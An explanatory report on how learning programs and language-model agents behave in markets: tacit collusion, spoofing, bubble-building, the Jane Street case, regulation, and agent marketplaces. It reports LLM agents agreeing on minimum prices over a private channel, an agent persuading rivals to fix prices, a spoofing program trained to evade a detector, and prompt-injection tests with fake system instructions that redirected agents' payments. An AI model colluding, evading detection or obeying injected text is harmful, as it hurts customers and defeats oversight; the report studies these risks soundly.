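This works only if each speculator can tell from the price what the other one did. Noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, also move the price. If their orders vary by only 1 or 2 units, a price of 115 is reason to suspect the other speculator, but if they vary by 50, the noise traders could have caused that price themselves.

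In the main experiments, two Q-learning programs replaced the speculators. Each program received the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, then chose from 15 order sizes. Each experiment had 1,000 separate runs, and each run continued until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds.

With little noise, nearly all the runs ended in price-trigger strategies. According to Dou and colleagues, the programs traded aggressively at first because this worked well against opponents that were still experimenting at random. As both continued, their profits fell. Occasional experiments then showed that holding back earned more after rounds in which the price had moved only moderately. When both held back, the price again moved moderately, so they held back in the next round too. After a large price movement, both still traded aggressively, which served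 as the punishment.

As the researchers expected, heavy noise broke this arrangement. But the programs still earned more than they would have in the Nash equilibrium, because they shared a bias in how they learned. In the example, suppose a program's rival orders 8 units and the noise traders either buy or sell 30. The program's profits are as follows.

| Program's order | Noise traders buy 30 | Noise traders sell 30 | Average |
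|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | −120 | 240 | 60 |
| 8 units | −176 | 304 | 64 |

Ordering 8 earns more on average, but its profits vary more. After a run of losses, the program's estimate for 8 falls and it stops choosing that order, so the estimate stays too low. After a run of gains, the program keeps ordering 8, and later results bring its estimate back down. When both programs stop placing large orders for this reason, both earn more. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price triggers.

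The programs' extra profits were highest when noise was very low or very high. Adding speculators reduced these profits under both mechanisms. Prices also became less informative about the asset's value, and other traders' orders moved prices more.

### How far these results carry

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. His objection has some merit in the learning-bias case, where neither program punishes the other. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier researchers who studied pricing programs would not count this case as collusion. But other traders get worse prices whether or not the programs punish each other, so the choice of word matters more for deciding whether someone broke the law than for judging the market.

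A more practical doubt is that the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds of training to settle. At one round per second during normal US trading hours, even 20 million would take more than three years. Firms would have to train their programs in simulators, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds already do. Two programs trained in separate simulators might not have learned to respond to each other in this way.

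Goldstein argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because programs have no awareness of being in a laboratory. That is true, but the simulated market could still differ from the real one. In the study of round trips, the same learning method produced a significant profit at one level of volatility and none at a more realistic level.

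### Bubbles for trend-followers

Programs that plan ahead may start price trends as well as hold back. Some investors buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen, so a speculator can profit by setting off a trend for them to follow.

Suppose each unit bought or sold moves the price by 1, and traders pay the average of the price before and after each trade. Two programs buy 5 units each, which raises the price from 100 to 110. Trend-followers see the rise and buy 10 units, which takes the price to 120. The programs then sell their 10 units, which brings the price back to 110, and the trend-followers sell theirs, which returns it to 100. The programs bought at an average of 105 and sold at 115, so they gain 100 between them, and the trend-followers lose 100. Because price impact is proportional to trade size here, the programs would have earned nothing if the trend-followers had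 not bought.

When the price peaks, each program does better by selling before the other. The first to sell its 5 units gets an average price of 117.5, while the other gets 112.5. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies this conflict as one of two obstacles to the scheme. The other is that the programs can do little to punish a partner if no large bubble forms.

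In simulations, reinforcement-learning programs with a planning module overcame both obstacles without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they learned to build bubbles together and then sell together. In one pattern Goldstein describes, the asset's value really does rise, the programs push the price well above the new value, and they then sell until the price returns to that value. Simpler Q-learning programs did not behave this way. Dou presents planning as the core technology behind agentic AI, but these experiments tested reinforcement-learning programs, not language models.

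### The Jane Street case

A trader can lose money moving one price and still profit if it earns more in another market that depends on that price. In July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, an American trading firm, of doing this with Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. The market for options on the index was much larger than the market for the shares.

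SEBI's main example was 17 January 2024. It alleged that Jane Street bought about 43.7 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures that morning, which held up the index, while building an options position equivalent to about 321 billion rupees that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day the firm sold the shares and futures. According to SEBI, it lost 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made 7.3 billion on the options.

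The interim order barred the firm from India's securities markets and impounded 48.4 billion rupees, or about $570 million, in alleged unlawful gains. Jane Street denied manipulation and described its trading as basic index arbitrage. By its account, the options implied a different price for the index than the shares did, so the firm bought the cheaper and sold the more expensive. Such arbitrage is useful because it brings the two prices back together.

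Much of the dispute is about the relative size of the positions. An arbitrageur normally buys about as much as it sells, so it earns the price difference whichever way the market moves. By SEBI's figures, the options position was more than seven times as large as the purchases, which left Jane Street with a large bet on a fall. But a firm can combine arbitrage with a bet on its honest forecast, so unequal positions don't by themselves prove that it bought shares to mislead anyone.

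SEBI lifted the trading ban later in July 2025, after Jane Street deposited the money in escrow. In September the firm appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, saying that SEBI had withheld documents it needed for its defence. The tribunal told SEBI to postpone its own hearing in the meantime, so no one had yet ruled on whether manipulation took place. SEBI did not allege that a program had learned the strategy by itself.

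### Hiding orders and slowing the market

An exchange can make spoofing harder by showing less of the order book. Wang, Wellman and the computer scientist Yevgeniy Vorobeychik tested this in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (2018). In their design, the exchange hides the buy and sell orders closest to the current price. A spoofer then has to place its false orders further away, where they have less influence, or risk trading at a bad price. In their simulations, this reduced manipulation and left traders better off under some conditions. Hiding orders also took useful information away from honest traders, so hiding more was not always better.

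Hiding data from programs that hold back together might replace one form of distortion with another. When Dou and colleagues gave their programs more data, such as past orders or longer price histories, the price-trigger strategies became more profitable, which seems to favour hiding data. But making prices less informative led the programs into the shared learning bias.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges use frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute all trades at a single price. Their main aim was to end the race to trade a few millionths of a second faster than others. The design could also hinder spoofing, because no one sees an order before the auction. A spoofer that wants others to see its buy order afterwards has to leave it in place during the auction and risk buying the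 shares. But that risk is small if the order is well below the market price, and the order can still mislead people if the exchange publishes unfilled orders after each auction.

Batching would do little about the other strategies. In the market that Dou and colleagues simulated, all the speculators' orders in a round already traded at one price, and the programs still learned to hold back. A trader can also spread a round trip over many auctions. Batching would also make investors wait for each auction, which matters to someone who has just bought a share and wants to offset the risk immediately.

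In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) proposes, more broadly, splitting markets so that people have somewhere to trade if they can no longer understand what programs are doing. He argues that programs can learn how people respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the programs. The trend-followers in the bubble experiments fit this description well. But splitting a market leaves fewer traders in each part, so a single large trader can move each part's price more easily.

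### Changing the reward and watching the trades

A firm can build constraints into its own programs, as Byrd did. He suggests using several recognisers together and says regulators could recommend or require this. The most reliable constraint in his experiments was removing the program's ability to cancel orders, but many honest businesses need that ability. Traders who offer to buy and sell all day, for example, have to cancel orders whenever news arrives, or others will trade with them at outdated prices.

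It is also unclear what a recogniser should look for in programs that jointly hold back their trading, because each one places moderate orders, as a cautious trader might. A firm could penalise its program for trading less than the Nash equilibrium amount, but it would have to know that amount, and the penalty would reduce its profit.

Regulators can watch for patterns across many firms. Public market data don't identify who placed each order, so only an exchange, a broker or a regulator can connect a false order to the sale it was meant to support. In a case like Jane Street's, they also need to see the trader's positions in both markets. Byrd reports that Wang and Wellman trained a spoofing program to disguise its orders as ordinary trading, alongside a detector that tried to catch it. A regulator that publishes its detection method may therefore help firms, or their learning programs,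 evade it.

### Whose intent?

US law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". To show that a person had this intent, a regulator can look for messages or a repeated pattern of orders that make sense only as a deception. A Q-learning program has a table of estimated rewards. The table may show that placing an order and cancelling it is profitable, but it contains no plan to deceive anyone. Under the CFTC's guidance, reckless trading is not spoofing either. Byrd infers that a firm whose program learned to spoof by accident may not have broken the current rule.

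This gives firms a reason not to test their programs. If a firm finds spoofing in a test and keeps using the program, the results are evidence that it knew, while a firm that never tested can say it didn't know. Requiring tests before use would remove that advantage. Goldstein makes a related point about collusion, where regulators have traditionally relied on evidence of communication or intent that learning programs may never produce.

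Lawmakers can instead define manipulation by its effect. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and traders can defend themselves by showing legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice. This approach, like the rule that FERC used against Linde, suits learning programs better, but it depends more on deciding what counts as a false signal. An honest trader who cancels a large order after bad news also leaves others with a mistaken idea of demand, and the trading record may look much like a spoofer's.

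## Pricing agents that keep each other's prices high

Trading programs can keep their profits up by placing smaller orders than they would under full competition, and a shop's pricing program can do so by not offering a discount. Customers use the shop's price to decide whether to buy, but rival sellers also use it to decide what to charge. A seller that expects rivals to match any discount may therefore give up a sale now to keep rivals' prices high later.

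Economists usually use the Bertrand game to study how pricing agents keep each other's prices high. Sellers choose their prices at the same time, and customers then decide how much to buy from each.

### When a discount costs more than it earns

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost nothing to make, and each sells

12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units.

| Situation | First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
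|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot Nash equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Monopoly price | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| First seller undercuts | 4.5 | 6 | 40.5 | 27 |

If the firms compete only once, both charge 4, because neither can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge 6. Two separate firms would also earn more at 6 than at 4, but either could then add 4.5 to its profit by cutting its price to 4.5 while the other stayed at 6.

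If the sellers meet repeatedly, the second can punish the cut by charging 4 for a while, much as the speculators in the trading example could return to larger orders. The first seller then earns at most 32 per round instead of 36, so two rounds of punishment cost it 8, more than it gained from the cut.

A price is supracompetitive if it is above the Nash equilibrium price of a single round. Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices supracompetitive without making an agreement or exchanging messages.

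Sellers have a much stronger incentive to undercut each other if their products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. When two sellers share the market at a high price, either one can almost double its profit by cutting its price slightly. In a single round, competition therefore pushes the price down to about the cost of production.

### Two programs near the monopoly price

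In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of Q-learning programs play a Bertrand game with similar but not identical products. Each unit cost 1 to make. The one-shot equilibrium price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The programs could choose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the equilibrium price to slightly above the monopoly price.

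Each program stored only the two prices from the previous round, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates to learn. The programs chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

The researchers measured the result by the profit gain,

(average profit − one-shot equilibrium profit)/(monopoly profit − one-shot equilibrium profit).

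In the example above, sellers that averaged 35 would have a profit gain of 75%. The programs' gains ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how long they experimented. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could not communicate.

Programs that gave little weight to future profits priced much more competitively. When Calvano and colleagues cut the weight on the next round's profit from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices made only modest gains. This suggests that the high prices depended on the programs' ability to respond to each other over time.

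Calvano and colleagues forced one pricing program to undercut the other for a single round to see how the programs would respond. The rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

### Was it really a punishment?

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the test on 1,024 newly trained pairs, with learning switched off, and found much the same pattern. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, prices took 4.7 rounds on average to recover, and the forced cut lost money in 92% of pairs.

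They then forced one program to raise its price instead. In 960 pairs, the rival again cut its own price, as the economists Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. A seller that wanted to protect high prices would have little reason to start a price war over an increase. In 914 pairs, prices also returned to the same pattern from all 225 possible situations, so they would have recovered after any disturbance.

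Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also held the strategy of each program's rival fixed and calculated the most profitable strategy against it. That strategy earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own. A single price cut didn't raise profits, but a longer plan that took account of the rival's reactions did, and the programs had never found that plan.

This seems to conflict with the original study, in which about half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and the programs gave up only 0.2% of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation checked only one change at a time. Differences in training also explain part of the gap. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best strategy still earned 10.4% more, but five pairs is a small sample.

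Finally, they matched programs that had trained with different partners. On a scale where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had run the same test with learning switched on, and the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% before partly recovering. The high prices are well established, but they seem to depend on behavior that two particular programs learned together. The evidence that either program could deter a capable new competitor is weak.

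### High prices without threats

If punishment doesn't explain the high prices, the programs may have stopped looking for more profitable ones. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning programs can keep charging prices above the competitive level once they stop experimenting. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted programs priced competitively if, after each round, they updated their estimates for every price they could have charged. Q-learning programs in first-price auctions also bid higher when they had information about options they hadn't chosen.

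Collusion also depends on how many prices the programs can choose from and how much they experiment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept training time fixed and increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200, which lowered the price index from 0.64 to 0.23. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which programs that experimented enough did not collude. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), two programs also collude less when they experiment at different rates, and each firm has an incentive to make its program experiment more.

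However, differences between sellers don't always lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion, and the economists Brown and MacKay showed that prices can rise when one firm updates faster than another. In the two-seller example, suppose the first seller sets its price once a day and the second can respond right away. The first knows that a higher price will lead the second to charge more, so it charges 4.29 and the second charges 4.07. They earn 32.1 and 33.2, more than the 32 each would earn if they chose at the same time. Neither threatens the other, and the second chooses its most profitable price each day.

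Training time limits how far the Q-learning results apply to real shops. At typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. A shop could train its program in a simulator instead, but the program would then face unfamiliar rivals in the real market, as trading programs do. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* also points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in commercial pricing.

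The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) used changes in pricing patterns to infer which stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The finding doesn't show what the programs had learned or whether they used reinforcement learning.

### Language models told to maximise profit

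A language model can set prices without a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, into a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent received its unit cost, both sellers' prices for up to 100 past rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and chose a price.

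The researchers compared two prompts, each in 21 runs. In both, they made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore different strategies. In the first, they added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they allowed risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales. They did not mention collusion or retaliation in either prompt.

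Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The first prompt produced clearly higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and brought total profits close to the monopoly level. With the second prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the one-shot equilibrium and the monopoly price.

When an agent with the first prompt competed against one with the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the second prompt charged less and earned more. A seller may therefore prefer the prompt that leads to lower prices, at least if its rival doesn't switch too.

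Telling the agents to value early profits more than later ones barely changed prices, which averaged 1.685 instead of 1.689, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first prompt and GPT-5.2, a model two years newer. Prices averaged 1.79, still well above the competitive level.

### Do the stated reasons affect the price?

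The agents' notes contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues classified these and found that 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of those came from agents with the first prompt.

A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, so the researchers tested whether the agents' notes had any effect. They returned to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, compared with a monopoly markup of about 0.92. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both replacements erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

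This is good evidence that worries about price wars affected the agents' choices. But the effect was small, and few notes mentioned price wars, so these worries probably explain only part of the high prices.

The agents' responses to each other were also mild. When a rival's price was lower by 1, an agent with the first prompt charged about 0.10 less in the next round, and one with the second prompt charged about 0.02 less. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, but it could equally be ordinary adjustment to a cheaper competitor, since in many Bertrand games the best response to a lower price is a lower price.

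### One model, two price levels

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, asked how much depends on how a firm connects the model to the market. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a market with identical products. The seller with the lowest price got all 1,000 sales, and sellers tied for the lowest price split them. Each unit cost the seller 0.10, and customers would pay at most 0.36. Many of the agents chose from 21 evenly spaced prices between 0.10 and 0.36.

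Two sellers that both charge 0.36 earn 130 each. If one of them drops to 0.347, the next price down, that seller takes the whole market and earns 247. The one-shot equilibrium prices for two sellers are 0.10, 0.113 and 0.126. When both charge 0.126, each earns 13, and neither gains by undercutting by one step because it would still earn 13.

Seven ordinary learning programs mostly reached these low prices when they played each other and copies of themselves for ten million rounds. But two copies of UCB, a program that favours options it has tried too rarely to rule out, stayed near the highest price, although each learned only from its own profits and could not target a rival for punishment.

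The researchers set up the language model as two main kinds of agent. The first, which might be called a "raw-history" agent, chose a price every round after reading a list of recent rounds that included its rival's prices. It resembled the agents of Fish and colleagues. The second, a "summary" agent, saw only a summary of its own results at each price. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it specified how often to use each price, and a program then drew prices at random in those proportions.

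Two raw-history agents kept prices high, and customers received 15% of the total gains from trade. Two summary agents quickly lowered prices, and customers received 95%.

Bichler and colleagues changed the raw-history set-up one feature at a time to find out which difference mattered. They used a market with similar but not identical products. Asking for a set of probabilities instead of a single price had little effect. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price index, as did summarising the history, and doing both lowered it further. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version had only five runs and results varied widely between runs.

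### Holding a high price while a rival undercuts it

Bichler and colleagues also put different kinds of agents in the same market. They found a recurring pattern they call "anchor-and-harvest", in which one agent keeps returning to a high price while another charges slightly less and takes its customers.

In one run, a raw-history agent faced a summary agent that decided every round and could also see its rival's prices. After about 45 rounds, the raw-history agent kept its price at 0.36. The summary agent matched that price two thirds of the time and undercut it by one step the rest of the time. On average, the summary agent earned about 169 per round and the raw-history agent about 87, which was still far more than the 13 it could expect at the top of the competitive range.

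When the researchers hid the rival's prices from the summary agent, it could still infer from its own sales that high prices worked. Prices now cycled, because the raw-history agent sometimes cut its price to win back customers and then raised it again. The table shows the lowest price on offer, averaged over the last 100 rounds. Each figure comes from a single run, except the range, which covers several mixed markets.

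| Agents in the market | Market price |
|---|---|
| One raw-history, one summary, rival prices visible | 0.356 |
| One raw-history, one summary, summary agent can't see rival's prices | 0.26 |
| Three agents, a mix of both kinds | 0.112–0.118 |
| Three raw-history agents | 0.26 |
| Four raw-history agents | 0.36 |

The four-agent result is surprising because more sellers usually mean more competition. But single runs can't show how the number of agents affects prices, and the four agents failed to keep prices up for the first 73 rounds.

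A high anchor doesn't hold against every opponent. One ordinary learning program, which could see its rival's prices, kept its own price one or two steps below the raw-history agent's and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the agent abandoned its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

### Agents that can talk to each other

The experiments described so far let agents communicate only through prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

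Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded without the channel, by matching prices to the penny through a public list. But matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, because all the agents paid the same wholesale price of 10, and identical sellers competing hard would also all charge the same price, just above 10. Anthropic's short account omits the prices, the model, the number of runs and what customers would pay, so readers can't tell how far the agents raised prices with or without the channel.

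Similar agents may also make the same choices simply because they reason alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Even though the agents could communicate, they all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

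Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses, reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its three competitors to fix prices, including $2.50 for standard items. Fish and colleagues cite this simulation as a sign that collusion could be worse in real markets, where agents have more ways to communicate than in the researchers' own experiment.

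### Rewarding price cuts and hiding prices

An online marketplace can make undercutting more profitable by showing cheaper sellers more prominently. In the two-seller example, suppose the better position moves three sales from the more expensive seller to the cheaper one. A seller that cuts its price from 6 to 4.5 then earns 54, instead of the 40.5 it would earn without the better position. That is 18 more than it earned at a price of 6, so losing 8 over two rounds at a price of 4 would no longer deter it.

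But this rule can also make price wars fiercer, which makes the threat of a price war more effective. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied such rules in theory and with Q-learning programs. They found that customers can benefit, but that the platform may have to consider sellers' past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. For example, it could let a seller that has cut its price keep the better position for some time, even if a rival matches the cut. But this may steer customers away from a product that suits them better.

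Hiding rivals' prices lowered prices between two raw-history agents, but it is hard to do in a real market, because customers need to see prices to compare them and a seller can usually see whatever its customers can. Hiding prices can also make programs that would compete anyway take longer to reach competitive prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, pairs of ordinary programs that used rivals' prices reached the competitive range within 10,000 rounds, while those that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000.

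Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could give pricing agents delayed or summarised data instead. This might weaken a simple pattern of matching high prices, but the cycles averaging 0.26 show that agents can keep prices high even when one can't see the other's price.

### Testing the program as the firm uses it

A regulator that read only the prompts in Fish and colleagues' experiments would have found nothing about collusion. Asking the model would not have helped either, because when the researchers did so, ChatGPT answered that it would not lead them to collude with other sellers.

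Bichler and colleagues therefore argue for testing the whole system, including the agent's inputs, its memory, how often it changes its price and its competitors. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's method of pairing programs with unfamiliar ones could form part of such a test. A firm would also need to record the model version, prompts, data and any human changes. Even a thorough audit could miss a combination of these conditions that occurs in the real market, and the firm would have to repeat the audit after changing the model or how the model is used.

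Regret can be used to test a seller's behaviour without inspecting its program. A seller's external regret is how much more it would have earned by always charging the best single price, if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. In Bichler and colleagues' market, two sellers that always charge 0.36 earn 130 each per round. Either could have earned 247 by always charging 0.347, so each has a regret of 117 per round, and the test flags them.

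The test can fail if sellers raise and lower their prices together. Suppose two sellers of identical products compete for one sale a day and split it when their prices match. Over eight days, both set a margin of 1 on four days, 2 on two days, 4 on one day and 8 on one day. Each earns 10 in total. If one seller had instead set a margin just under 8 every day, it would have won only one sale and earned about 8. Fixed margins just under 4, 2 or 1 would also have earned about 8. Neither seller has any external regret, yet their average margin is 2.5, while competition would push it close to zero.

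A stricter measure, swap regret, is calculated separately for each price a seller charged, using only the occasions on which it charged that price. In this example, a seller that replaced its margin of 8 with one just below it would have earned almost 8 that day instead of 4, so it fails the stricter test. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that two sellers with no swap regret can't keep prices much above cost in a market like theirs. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) have proposed an audit based on a similar idea, using data that the seller's own program collects.

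The regulator would have to test every important seller. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) showed that near-monopoly prices can arise when one seller uses a program with no external regret and another sets its prices to exploit how that program learns. The first seller would pass a test of external regret. The regulator would also have to estimate what each seller would have sold at other prices, which is much harder in a real market than in a simulation.

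### What competition law covers

In the main US case about pricing software, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using confidential information from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data to recommend current rents, and to train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

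These terms would not have changed the experiments by Calvano and colleagues or by Fish and colleagues, because the agents used only their own results and the prices that any competitor could see.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, is broader. It covers "common pricing algorithms", meaning those that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing others into adopting its recommended prices. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. If two shops use the same language model, the model could meet the definition, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

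European Union law likewise prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", a term for coordination that falls short of an agreement. The law allows firms to adapt independently to what their competitors do. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its algorithm's conduct much as it is for an employee's.

UK law makes a similar distinction. In 2016, the Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, an online poster seller, for agreeing with a competitor not to undercut each other on Amazon. People at the two firms had made the agreement and then used repricing software to carry it out.

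Under these rules, Anthropic's two experiments would probably have different legal results if real shops were involved. Agents that agreed on minimum prices through a private channel would leave a record much like an ordinary cartel's, and their owners would struggle to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. There would be no agreement to prosecute if the agents reached the same prices by watching a public list, although customers would pay just as much.

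## Marketplaces run by language-model agents

Pricing agents respond mainly to prices. When an agent shops for someone, its choice also depends on the wording of a listing, the seller's rating and name, and which offer comes first, so a seller can gain by manipulating any of these.

### A simulated market for restaurant meals

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulation, developed mostly at Microsoft, for studying markets with language-model agents on both sides. Each customer and each business has its own agent. A customer's agent can search for businesses, message their agents, and pay for an order that a business's agent proposes.

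The researchers invented the customers and businesses. Their larger restaurant market had 100 customers and 300 restaurants, and a typical customer wanted a plate of flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. To the customer, an order that met every request was worth twice the food's usual price, and any other order was worth nothing. For food that usually costs 10, a customer who pays 9 at a suitable restaurant gains 11, while one who pays 8 at a restaurant without live music loses 8. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

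When the market gave each agent the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the greatest possible welfare. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did worse, but still better than a simple rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores amenities, which the agents could ask about. Qwen3-14b, a smaller open model, sometimes stopped without paying or bought far too much.

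When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft reports the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 as 1,800 units to 600. Most models contacted only a few restaurants no matter how many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, and that the agents then accept one of the first offers they receive.

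### The first offer wins

In a separate test, agents chose the first of three proposals 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality.

That range is too high for some models. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The proposals in this test seem to have been equally good, and a related test of search rankings used three identical businesses. A customer loses nothing when an agent takes the first of three equal offers, so the result shows a strong preference for early offers but not how much quality an agent would give up for speed.

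Taking the first offer can cost the customer money when offers differ. Suppose a customer values a meal at 20, and three suitable restaurants offer it for 12, 10 and 8, with the most expensive offer arriving first and the cheapest last. An agent that takes the first offer gains 8 for the customer instead of 12. The two slower restaurants can't win the sale by cutting their prices, so they have a reason to invest in faster replies.

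No one seems to have published a full rerun of these experiments on newer models. The closest work concerns the order of offers. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that shopping agents still strongly favoured options they saw early. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats a model's choices as evidence of a preference for price or quality only if the model overcomes the first-proposal effect.

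*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found a related effect in a market where agents post offers to buy or sell. The first offer influenced later ones, even from agents on the other side of the market that had not yet made an offer. One model partly reversed this pattern. None of these studies repeats the welfare comparison or the tests with manipulative sellers.

### Text written for the buyer's agent

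For those tests, Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses misleading descriptions, with false awards, thousands of invented happy customers, or warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. They also tried prompt injection, hiding commands to an agent in text that it reads as information. One description contained a fake system instruction to always choose a particular restaurant. A stronger version contained an emergency notice saying that a rival had closed because of an E. coli outbreak.

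Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business.

Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate through descriptions, but in some conditions it still took the first proposal every time. A seller who can't deceive such an agent can therefore still try to reply first. The sellers in these tests used fixed descriptions, but a real seller could keep rewriting one until it worked.

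*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the effect of sales talk as an amount of money. If an agent is as likely to buy a lamp at 11 with a "bestseller" badge as the same lamp at 10 without one, the badge offsets a price premium of 1. The measure lets an operator compare a badge with a review or a discount. It is less useful for comparing models, because an agent that hardly reacts to price will appear to value every badge highly.

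*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets like car repair, where only the seller knows what the customer needs. When agents traded repeatedly, the sellers' agents got away with widespread fraud because the customers' agents looked mostly at prices. In one-off trades between agents based on GPT-5.1, the market largely broke down unless sellers were liable for bad service.

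### Firms that undercut each other into bankruptcy

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates two ways a market of language-model agents can fail. In the first, "The Crash", five firms sell the same product for 365 days. About 30 customers arrive each day, compare a few firms' prices and buy from the cheapest. Each unit costs a firm 1, and it also pays 2 a day in overheads and a tax of 5% on its cash.

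The table shows the results when customers compared three firms.

| Model running the firms | Share of firms that went bankrupt | Final average price (unit cost = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Firms run by Gemini cut their prices below cost until most had failed, and the survivor then charged customers far more. Those run by GPT followed a similar pattern. This is almost the opposite of what happened in the pricing experiments where agents kept each other's prices high.

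Each figure comes from three runs, so 87% means 13 firms out of 15. The simulation's rules are also harsh. By the paper's formula, a firm that started with the standard 500 in cash and sold everything at cost would go bankrupt in about 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax.

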